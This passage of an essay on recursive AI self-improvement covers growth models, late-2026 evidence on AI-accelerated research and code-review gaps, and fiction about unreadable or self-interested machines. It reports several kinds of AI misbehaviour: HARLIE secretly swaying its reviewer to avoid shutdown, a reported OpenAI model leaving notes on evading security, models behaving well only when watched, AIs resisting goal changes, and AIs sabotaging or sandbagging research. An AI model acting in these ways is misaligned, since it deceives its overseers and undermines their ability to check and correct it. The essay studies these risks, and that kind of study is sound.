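The 40 months in the *AI 2027* timeline come from the same formula, with T = 4 months and r = 0.9. When r is close to 1, a small change in r greatly changes the total time. With T = 12 months, all generations together take ten years if r is 0.9 and a hundred years if r is 0.99.

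Infinitely many generations in 24 months would not necessarily produce unlimited intelligence. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before, all of them together add only twice what the first one did. The value of r also cannot stay at 0.5 forever, because training a model and running experiments take time. If no generation can take less than a month, the loop in the first column reaches that floor at its fifth generation, after 22.5 months, and from then on produces one a month. That pace is steady, but it is twelve times the original, which can still be far too fast for the people around it.

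When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that r would stay below 1. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* expresses this as a single equation, du/dt = su, in which the rate of upgrades is proportional to the number already made. The solution is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling counts as a generation, r is exactly 1. The post also tries a more elaborate set of equations, which produce extremely sharp takeoffs for many settings. Either result is mathematically possible, so choosing between them requires evidence about research.

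### What makes the next round quicker or slower

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with three quantities. The gain is how much a better AI adds to later research, the hardness is how much more difficult further improvement becomes, and the delay is how long an improvement takes to increase research ability. A larger gain lowers r, while growing hardness or a lengthening delay raises it.

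*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of these forces. The paper measures the loop by an elasticity, E, which is the percentage by which algorithmic improvement speeds up when algorithms become one percent better while the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Progress accelerates by itself if E is above 1. If E stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before, so an E of 2 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and an E of about 0.74 to an r of 1.2.

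In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, E has been well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. Those industries kept up their pace only by putting more and more effort into research. AI adds another path: better algorithms make more capable AI, which can then find better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole path. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say that even fully automated research need not lead to Good's explosion.

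Computing power can raise or lower r. Revenue from better AI pays for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But if AI labor grows faster than the supply of chips, the AIs will have to wait for experiments, as the copies of Agent-3 do in *AI 2027*. Experiments already use most of the chips. By one estimate, final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. Chips also need data centers, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

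Uneven skills can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part almost free cuts the total cost by about half, and then the savings stop. Anyone who measured r during the spurt would expect an explosion. Similarly, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve at most twofold, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it.

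### The doubters

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the case against an intelligence explosion in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argued that the more closely we examine the hidden assumptions, "the less plausible the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes".

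One of his arguments concerns compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions a computer can carry out. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate itself. Suppose programmers write a compiler that produces faster code and translate it with their old one. The new compiler runs slowly at first, because the old one produced its instructions. If it then translates its own text, the result runs faster. A third translation changes nothing, because the same compiler working on the same text gives the same instructions. Programmers have had self-improving software of this kind for decades, and it soon reaches a point where it can't improve further unless somebody writes a better compiler.

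Chiang's other main argument starts from human intelligence. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, by cowtrix, sets out the argument's steps in order to answer them. According to this argument, an intelligence explosion would require a person with an IQ of 300 to know how to raise another such person's IQ to 350, and nothing suggests that being very clever brings this knowledge. The brain's wiring is too complex for anyone to find a single adjustment that raises intelligence. Speed would not help much either, because a program as able as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, is like an average person locked in a room for a hundred years with one programming task. Chiang also doubted that an intelligence can become more general without limit.

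He did think recursive self-improvement happens, but across human civilization as a whole, where people build on one another's tools and discoveries. This is the most persuasive part of his case because it explains how knowledge has kept growing even though individual brains have not improved.

cowtrix replies that steps of 50 IQ points make the task look harder than it is. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might manage a student with 301, and fifty such steps would do the rest. But this works only if each step is about as easy as the one before, so the reply assumes an r close to 1 or below it, which is the very thing in dispute. His answer about the knob is better. AI does have one, namely computing power, and engineers can turn it without understanding the network that results. Nobody can attach a second brain to a person, but a company can buy more chips. He grants that generality may have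 a limit but sees no reason for it to lie near the human level.

de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, agrees with most of Chiang's essay, including the point about civilization, and objects that he imagines computers left to themselves. Researchers and AI already improve AI together. On this view Chiang's two halves don't fit, since a machine that has joined civilization's loop doesn't need to run a private one. The compiler argument has a similar weakness. A compiler only translates, and the step Chiang reserved for people, writing a better one, is the kind of work that AI now partly does.

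None of this shows that an explosion will happen. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet called one impossible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, tests his arguments but doesn't make the whole case for an explosion. The arguments in Chiang's essay should be tested in the same limited way. The replies weaken his claim that the loop can't start, but his doubts about how far it would go remain.

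Reed (2026) gives a different argument for those doubts in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that automated research would quickly lead to a machine that is good at everything. Under the heading *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, he argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. By contrast, Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recalls AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go in days by playing itself millions of times. Go is ideal for this because each game supplies a new problem and a score with almost no effort. If Reed is right, a data center could get better and better at AI research while its products improved slowly at, say, running a hospital.

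### Vinge without the singularity

Even Vinge considered that the singularity might not happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told an audience that a good science fiction writer should always consider alternatives, and described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never learn to write the software a singularity would need. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better hardware then falls because nobody can use it, and manufacturers slow down although no physical law requires it. Research on new materials also stagnates because it depends on better computers. Vinge imagines aging nerds in old-folks homes asking where the singularity is in 2040, when it has still not arrived.

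This reverses the self-improvement loop, since each disappointment slows the next advance. In the 2005 talk, Vinge had given a rule for this slowdown as a joking counterpart to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling. His rule was that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Hardware ten times better would add one unit of software effectiveness, and the next unit would require hardware a hundred times better than the original. If each tenfold gain takes longer than the last, r is above 1.

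Vinge described three futures without a singularity. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and perhaps ends in war. The second is a long golden age in which a smaller population lives well and has thousands of years to catch up on the insights it missed. In the third, civilization goes through cycles of disaster and recovery. Vinge found this much more plausible than the golden age.

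Vinge had already set a novel in a world like the last of these. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving. People have accumulated so much old code that programmers either dig up a program that does the job or reinvent it. In a summary of the 2007 talk, the Long Now Foundation (2007) describes the enduring heroes of such a future as archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. The old software in this novel is useful but often a mess, whereas in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published seven years earlier, an ancient archive of instructions builds a superintelligence.

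The novel shows that a long technological future without an explosion can be coherent and even exciting, but it can't show that such a future is likely. Vinge still thought that, barring a catastrophe, a singularity was the most likely outcome for the near future. He also listed the failed dreams he imagined as symptoms to look for, and so far the main ones have not appeared. Demand for advanced chips, for example, is rising rather than falling. In his scenario, stagnation came partly from a limit on the complexity that human programmers can manage, which matters less if machines do some of the programming.

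### The pace in late 2026

Companies do most of the measuring, usually on their own products. OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of the computing power and 40 percent of the staff.

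These figures show that AI is helping, and the company says people remain central to the work. The figures don't show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work this out in September 2026 by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without more people or chips.

1. The return to research. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so they set this at 1.
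2. The effect of better algorithms on ability. They took ability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and estimated this number at 6.5. Tripling efficiency then adds about seven points to the score.
3. The extra research that one more point brings. Nobody has measured this well, but it must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent.

To estimate the third number, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart, the earlier one released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers had said in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Even using the engineers' figure, which they thought was very likely too high, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. They also thought the loop was getting stronger.

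The margin is small. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and a newer estimate cited in the paper is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the paper's 9 percent. But OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises.

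Ramez Naam, a futurist who also writes science fiction, was more doubtful. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Under the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that weak would mean that AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This range overlaps with the gain of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported for themselves in a METR survey. Naam added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

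Newer evidence came in November from an outside study of Anthropic. The company has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, then invited METR to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training data and staff interviews. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out greater computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic made two years of progress in one, and nearly ten months of the extra year came from using AI.

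METR's estimate is the best available, but it is hard to check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details might help competitors. Investors might well welcome evidence that the company's AI is speeding up its own development. But Anthropic had said in August that it was still below the line, so METR's result did not simply repeat the company's view.

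Others thought the doubling understated the change. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI speeds up only the research work and doesn't supply more chips or data, so research itself must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the result as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's own accounting supports him, because it attributes half of progress to algorithms. Doubling overall progress therefore takes roughly a threefold speed-up in algorithms, which the story reaches only in January 2027. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

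Progress can still double in pace even if the loop can't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs. At that strength, a 1 percent improvement from outside the loop leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent. AI would more than double the effect of everything people put in, but progress would slow again if they stopped adding researchers and chips.

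Anthropic's test scores don't settle the question either. According to 80,000 Hours, the line through them suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. If the new line is straight, progress is steady but faster, and r returned to 1 after a single jump. In an explosion, the line would keep bending upward. One year of scores is too little to tell which is happening.

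## Whether people can check what a machine has written

People can become unable to check a machine's work even if its self-improvement never speeds up. Asimov's roboticists could no longer understand their Machines within ten rounds of design, and Forbin's team could no longer follow Colossus once it had a language of its own. E. M. Forster described a similar loss in a 1909 story in which people had designed everything themselves.

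### The repairer that needs repair

In *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Its builders left full directions, but their successors each mastered only a portion, and the better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbor's. In the end "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the story's Mending Apparatus, which fixes whatever breaks, as an early image of a machine that maintains itself.

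Vashti, a lecturer, starts to hear gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair that never comes. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that complaints can only reach it through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. That committee also refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained, so she can't find out how common the faults are. People also get used to the faults. They come to accept the sighs as part of the symphony, and put up with mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. Then beds fail to appear all over the world. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public sympathizes and agrees to wait.

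Forster's people could once have checked the Machine, because the directions existed, but they gradually gave up the means of doing so. Some years before the breakdown, they abolished the respirators that let them visit the surface, and a popular lecturer urged his audience to beware of first-hand ideas. Near the end, someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is in France. The story is satire, and a real system of that size would probably have more than one repair service. But it shows that people can stop understanding a design even when no machine helped create it.

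Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) adds computers that design robots. Guests at a resort called Delos fight and seduce robots in imitations of Rome, medieval Europe and the Wild West. In the transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *Westworld (1973)*, a supervisor tells a meeting that breakdowns had matched the computer's predictions until six weeks earlier. Then they rose in Roman World and spread to Medieval World and Western World, and more and more of them affected the robots' central mechanisms. He compares the pattern to an infectious disease. When a colleague says he can't believe in a disease of machinery, the supervisor replies that these machines are almost as complicated as living organisms, that other computers designed some of them, and that "We don't know exactly how they work."

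Nobody follows up on the remark. A robot rattlesnake then bites a guest, although it is programmed not to strike, and the technicians who examine it find no damage, tampering or other clue to the cause. Someone proposes closing the resort for a month, but the others at the meeting decide to turn away new guests and keep the ones already there. Soon the robots are killing guests, and the technicians suffocate in their control room after they cut the power and the doors lock.

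The supervisors at Delos could check machines they couldn't explain by comparing the number of failures with the predicted rate, which gave them six weeks' warning. Doctors rely on similar counts for drugs whose workings they only partly understand. The warning didn't help at Delos because nobody would close the resort in response. Crichton never says whether the robots designed by computers failed first, so the film is weak evidence against machine design itself. The designers' absence matters when the supervisors take the snake apart, because they have nobody to ask about it.

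### Plans from a designer with something to gain

In David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), people can reject a machine's design before anyone builds it. HARLIE is a self-aware computer that programs itself. The company that owns it wants to switch it off and sell the parts unless it can turn a profit, and assigns the psychologist David Auberson to prove that it can. HARLIE responds by proposing a greater machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device (G.O.D.), which would give it access to all knowledge. The specifications take up 180,000 feet of printout, according to Novotny (2019).

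That is about 34 miles of paper, or some 196,000 eleven-inch pages. A director who read a page every two minutes, forty hours a week, would finish in a little over three years. He would still have to work out whether the assembled parts would do what HARLIE promised, and what else they might do.

HARLIE also needs the answer to be yes to survive. A board in this position would normally ask an independent expert, and the obvious one is Stanley Kroft, who invented the process that made HARLIE possible. But HARLIE has been writing to Kroft in secret. Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder, and he bullies the board into approving the plans. No one discovers until afterwards that the new machine will be useful mainly to HARLIE.

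For this to work, HARLIE only had to produce more than anyone could read and win over the person best able to judge it. The specifications didn't need to contain a single false line. Human contractors also have an interest in their own bids, so customers show the plans to a competitor. HARLIE has no competitor, because it is the first machine of its kind. The directors weren't fair judges either. Novotny notes that Elzer and Dorne, who led the case against HARLIE, had already decided to shut it down, so they might have rejected a sound design as readily as a selfish one.

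More time and an honest expert might have saved Gerrold's board, but they would not help in Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* (2012), where AI has overtaken human intelligence. Anime News Network's *Beatless (novel)* describes the results as beings that mankind does not yet fully comprehend, made of materials too advanced for human technology. Hase calls such products Red Boxes. *Specials for Beatless*, a set of episode summaries for the animated version, uses the name for Kouka, Snowdrop and Methode, humanlike robots of the same class as the heroine, Lacia.

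Seventeen-year-old Arato Endo becomes Lacia's owner. Neither he nor anyone he might hire can inspect her, so he has to go by how she behaves, and she looks and talks like a girl he would want to trust. Good conduct is evidence, but the robots at Delos also behaved as predicted for most of the resort's history. Arato has further reason for doubt if a review on Manga Bookshelf is right that Higgins, the computer that runs everything, engineered the events of the story because it was frustrated and wanted to move forward. In that case, people have been living with machines that serve a plan they can't discover by examining the machines.

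### Clean source, dirty program

Insisting on source code that a person can read isn't enough to avoid these problems. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), the published version of his Turing Award lecture. His example uses a compiler, the kind of translating program that Chiang used in his argument.

1. A dishonest programmer changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own. The password program's source still looks innocent, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can spot the trick.
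2. He adds a second trick. Whenever the compiler translates the source of a compiler, it puts both tricks into the result.
3. He translates this doctored compiler once and installs it. Then he deletes both tricks from the source.

From then on, the source code is clean. Someone could read every line of the password program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and translate both again from scratch. The secret password would still work, because the installed compiler would put the tricks back. Thompson added that the same thing could be done at lower levels, down to the hardware's built-in code, where it would be even harder to find.

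In Lawrence Kesteloot's short story "Coding Machines" (2009), programmers chasing a bug find that their compiler adds instructions that nobody on the team wrote, and they come to suspect that no human wrote them. Thompson's culprit was a person, and the story adds very little to his warning to turn it into a fear about AI. A program that could hide in the tools people use to build programs would not need to escape, since people would install it themselves.

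In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a defense against the original trick, called diverse double-compiling. A tester translates the clean source of the suspect compiler with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the suspect is supposed to, although its instructions will differ because a different tool produced them. The tester then uses the new compiler to translate the same source. If the suspect has no hidden tricks, the final product should match it bit for bit, and if it has them, the two will differ. The method needs a second compiler that does not contain the same tricks. It also proves only that the program matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

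The method does not work for AI models that help to train their successors. Reviewers can read the training code, but a model also learns from data, and an earlier model may have produced much of it. If a company that distrusted its model had another firm's model produce the data instead, the resulting successor would differ from the original even if both data-producing models were honest. The difference would therefore not show that either model had tampered with the data.

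One version of an AI may already have left messages for later ones. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI employees had found notes in the company's systems written by one of its own AIs. The notes reportedly described how future versions could get around security measures. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Schlak could not establish which model wrote the notes. If the report is accurate, this was an easy case because the AI had written in words that people could read, whereas nobody would have found the same advice by reading the numbers that make up a model.

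### Who reads the code now

AI already writes most of the code at some companies, including Anthropic. At another company, which uses frontier models heavily but does not build them, the share of code changes labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. Neither company is typical. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, over 70 percent of developers said they used AI every day, though some may only ask it questions.

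The best evidence so far on checking comes from the second company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools, and staff reached the target in the tenth month.

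| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more people writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By these figures, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before but still fell far behind. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, and because the total had also grown, the number of these pull requests rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through on an AI's approval alone.

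The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change than to open a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging and drew about 9 percent more comments, so reviewers who did look at them seem to have taken some care. He and colleagues treat these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

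One explanation is that the lost reviews had not been catching much. Even before AI took over the writing, half of all changes went through without a written comment, and a silent approval may follow a careful reading or a glance. A less comfortable explanation is that a change is undone only if somebody notices the fault, and the people who would notice no longer look. Vashti's friends stopped complaining too, so a count of complaints would have made the Machine appear to be improving. The data are consistent with both explanations, and ruling out the second would take longer than the study's 28 months.

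Reports from the AI companies contain less evidence. Schlak writes that Anthropic's developers must check the AI's code line by line, because it too often invents something that doesn't work. This account describes what the job requires but includes no records of how often people do it. The other company's records suggest what tends to happen when the amount of code triples.

Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who had written his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang thinks that AI is still poor at judging its own results, and calls verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". An AI that can't tell a good change from a bad one may stop improving after a single round. On this view, weak checking protects people from an intelligence explosion, at least for now. But it doesn't protect them from ordinary faults, which can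 spread through a company's software. Weak checking also gives AI companies a strong reason to build better automatic checkers, and each success would remove another reason to keep people involved.

### How much checking is enough

A check is of little use if nobody knows how often it fails. Companies can measure this by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the reviewers catch. They can also use the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so his 15 are probably about half of all the faults, and the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

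The estimate holds only if the reviewers work independently. Two AI reviewers that come from the same model will tend to find and miss the same faults. Suppose they find 20 each and 19 are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 21, which is the number they have already found between them, even if fifty more remain. High coverage by AI reviewers, such as the 84 percent at the company that He and colleagues studied, therefore means much more if the reviewer has different origins from the writer. Wheeler's second compiler has to be unrelated to the first for the same reason, and Kroft was a poor reviewer because HARLIE had reached him first.

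Adequate checking must also cover the program that runs, because checking only the source code would miss the kind of tampering in Thompson's example. Programmers can test the finished program, watch it in use and compare copies built with different tools. For a trained model, they mostly have to rely on testing and watching. A capable model might behave well only when its inputs suggest that someone is watching, so the safety team in *AI 2027* stages situations in which nobody seems to be watching.

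Mathematical proof could in principle help people check machines they cannot understand. More than twenty years ago the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. A short, simple program can verify a proof that took a far better mind to find, so people could accept a Red Box with a proof attached without understanding how it worked. Schlak notes that such proofs are very hard to construct. They also cover only the requirements that somebody has managed to write down. For example, HARLIE might have proved that its device would answer any question, but the board would still not have known whose interests the answers would serve.

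No company can check everything to this standard, and most code doesn't need it. A button of the wrong color can wait until a customer complains, but a mistake in the code that trains the next model may affect everything that model later writes. He and colleagues studied a company that had set a target only for output. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

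Reviewers also need the power to impose delays. If the release date is fixed but the amount of code can grow, checking is the only part of the work that can shrink. In *Westworld*, the supervisors at Delos had good figures showing a worrying trend, and they had a proposal to close for a month, but the resort was still full of guests the next morning.

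## Whether a machine's purpose survives the rewriting

People who can't check a new machine may still trust it because they trusted the machine that designed it. This works only if the new machine keeps the old one's purpose. Most of the stories about loyal machines assume that it does, while Lem's Golem abandons its purpose as it grows. Isaac Asimov and Roger Williams each wrote a story in which the machines keep their laws word for word, but the outcome is still bad for people.

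### The same laws with a different result

In Asimov's "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), Earth has banned robots, and their manufacturer, U.S. Robots, wants to bring them in. Robots have worked only in space, mostly among trained scientists and engineers. On Earth they would meet everybody, and the Second Law of Robotics makes a robot obey any human being. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes the story's question of whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent man who doesn't understand what he is asking for. The company therefore builds the George series, robots that begin by obeying everyone and gradually learn whose orders to follow. George Ten gets stuck on the problem and asks to discuss it with George Nine, the previous model.

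The two robots first advise the company to start with simple robot birds and insects that correct ecological problems, so that people get used to having robots around. These machines would do so little that they wouldn't need the Three Laws. The company then switches both Georges off and puts them into storage, but now and then their power rises enough for them to exchange a few words, and in these exchanges they finish the reasoning they were built for.

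1. A robot should obey the human being who is fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order.
2. Skin color, sex and physical disability have nothing to do with this kind of fitness.
3. Neither does being made of metal, which is also only a matter of the body.
4. Of everyone the Georges have met, each considers the other the fittest.
5. Under the laws, then, the Georges are human beings, and other robots should obey and protect them ahead of the people who built them.

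Nobody has changed a word of the laws. The company asked for a way to rank human beings, and from the third step on the Georges use the ranking to decide who is one. Correcting this apparent mistake would take a definition of "human being", which the laws never contained. Asimov Reviews notes that Asimov also redefined "human being" in *The Naked Sun* and *Foundation and Earth*. Clarke notes that in another Asimov novel the characters realize that the laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". The designers in that novel are people who deliberately narrow the definition, whereas the Georges arrive at theirs by carrying out their assignment conscientiously.

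The company gets no warning, because the Georges' advice about birds and insects is good and they have harmed nobody. George Nine's agreement adds little to George Ten's opinion, because both come from the same designers and have had much the same education. The birds and insects have no laws, because the Georges saw no need for them. If a later robot builds on those designs, it will have no laws to reinterpret.

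In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in the mid-1990s and published online in 2002, the programmer Lawrence takes a better precaution. He builds a line of computers called Intellects that obey Asimov's laws, and each new one inherits code and memories from earlier ones. He avoids the Georges' problem by giving the owner's orders precedence over a stranger's. He also keeps the source code secret and relies on a huge table of associations that each machine writes for itself as it learns. The laws are so entangled with the rest of the table that a machine without them probably couldn't reason or speak English. The military therefore can't turn his machines into weapons by removing the laws.

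Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, which has ten million processors, with money and a new kind of chip from a manufacturer. During one of their television appearances, a man in the studio opens fire with a rifle. Prime Intellect then refuses to let Lawrence go back on stage. When he threatens to order it to cooperate, it replies that it can't, because the First Law, which protects his life, outranks the Second. Lawrence finds this "annoying, but also very good".

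Prime Intellect later learns to use the physical effect behind its chips to move matter and energy anywhere, and rebuilds first itself and then the world. It saves Caroline, who is dying of cancer, ends hunger and scarcity, and doesn't allow anyone to die. Mental Floss, in a roundup of novels about the singularity, says Caroline struggles to find meaning in this world and uses acts of extreme violence to get as close to death as the machine permits.

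In this story the machine's purpose survives the rewriting unchanged. The machine protects everyone as it protected Lawrence from the gunman, but it is now strong enough to do so everywhere and forever. The law that once made one man miss a television appearance now prevents anyone from taking a serious risk. Plenty of readers would accept that in return for never falling ill, but Prime Intellect doesn't give people the choice. Lawrence made sure the army couldn't remove the law from the machine, and as a result he can't easily correct it himself.

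### A machine with a successor

In 1965, Good recalled a story in which "a machine refused to design a better one", but he gave neither its title nor its author. He had raised the same possibility in 1962 without mentioning a story. He wrote then that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but that people could let it improve itself instead, for example "by becoming larger".

Good saw the refusal as selfishness, but an unselfish machine could have a better reason. A machine that cares only about curing a disease may set back the cure by designing a successor, if it can't be sure that the successor will care about this too. Its own makers were in the same position when they were about to switch on something cleverer than themselves without knowing what its goals would be. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it,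 and this machine would need its successor to be just as docile towards it.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that a goal-directed system will nearly always reject a change to its goal, because it judges the change by how well the result would serve the goal it has now. He imagined a system that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it to enjoy burning them. The altered system would be content, but the present one would foresee the burned books and resist. The argument doesn't assume that the system fears death or is attached to itself. Omohundro also argued that such systems would try to improve themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Self-improvement conflicts with keeping the goal whenever an improvement might change it.

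Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks an AI's wish to protect its goal will usually outweigh any wish to improve itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the usual reasons people should fear a more capable AI to an AI that is considering building one. Salib works through the ways a paper-clip-making AI might try to keep its successor on its side.

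- It could copy its goal into the successor. But if the goal gives each machine credit only for the clips that it makes itself, the copy is a stronger competitor for the same steel.
- It could have both machines trained by a single shared score. But a trained system often learns to value something that merely went along with the score. The old machine may have learned to love bending metal, while the successor discovers that casting clips is quicker and learns to love casting. The successor makes more clips, and the old machine regards it as a disaster.
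- It could make millions of exact copies of itself. However, large organizations often behave in ways that none of their members want, and a goal such as "maximize the metal that I bend" again turns copies into rivals.
- It could leave its program alone and get faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively safe for the machine, but it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Even a human mind running at enormous speed might come to want different things.

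The shared score fails for a reason researchers have observed in practice. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib's other example is people. Natural selection favored having descendants, but it produced people who care about food and sex, and they kept caring about them after Darwin explained where these desires came from.

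Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib goes through all six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
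| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |

He expects the third row, because easier problems usually get solved first. Anyone who has seen *Terminator 2* can understand the risk, only a few experts can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects AI progress to level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He doubts that the alarming rows at the bottom would turn out badly, because they are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would be about to solve alignment themselves.

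Salib also considers whether competition would drive AIs to improve, as it does people. He thinks they might cooperate more easily, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. They might also stop people from building better AI by spoiling data, planting bugs and faking results that lead researchers into dead ends. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 also does research badly on purpose, but it wants to shape its successor rather than prevent one. People who saw only the sabotage might find it hard to tell which motive was behind it.

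### Reasons to build it anyway

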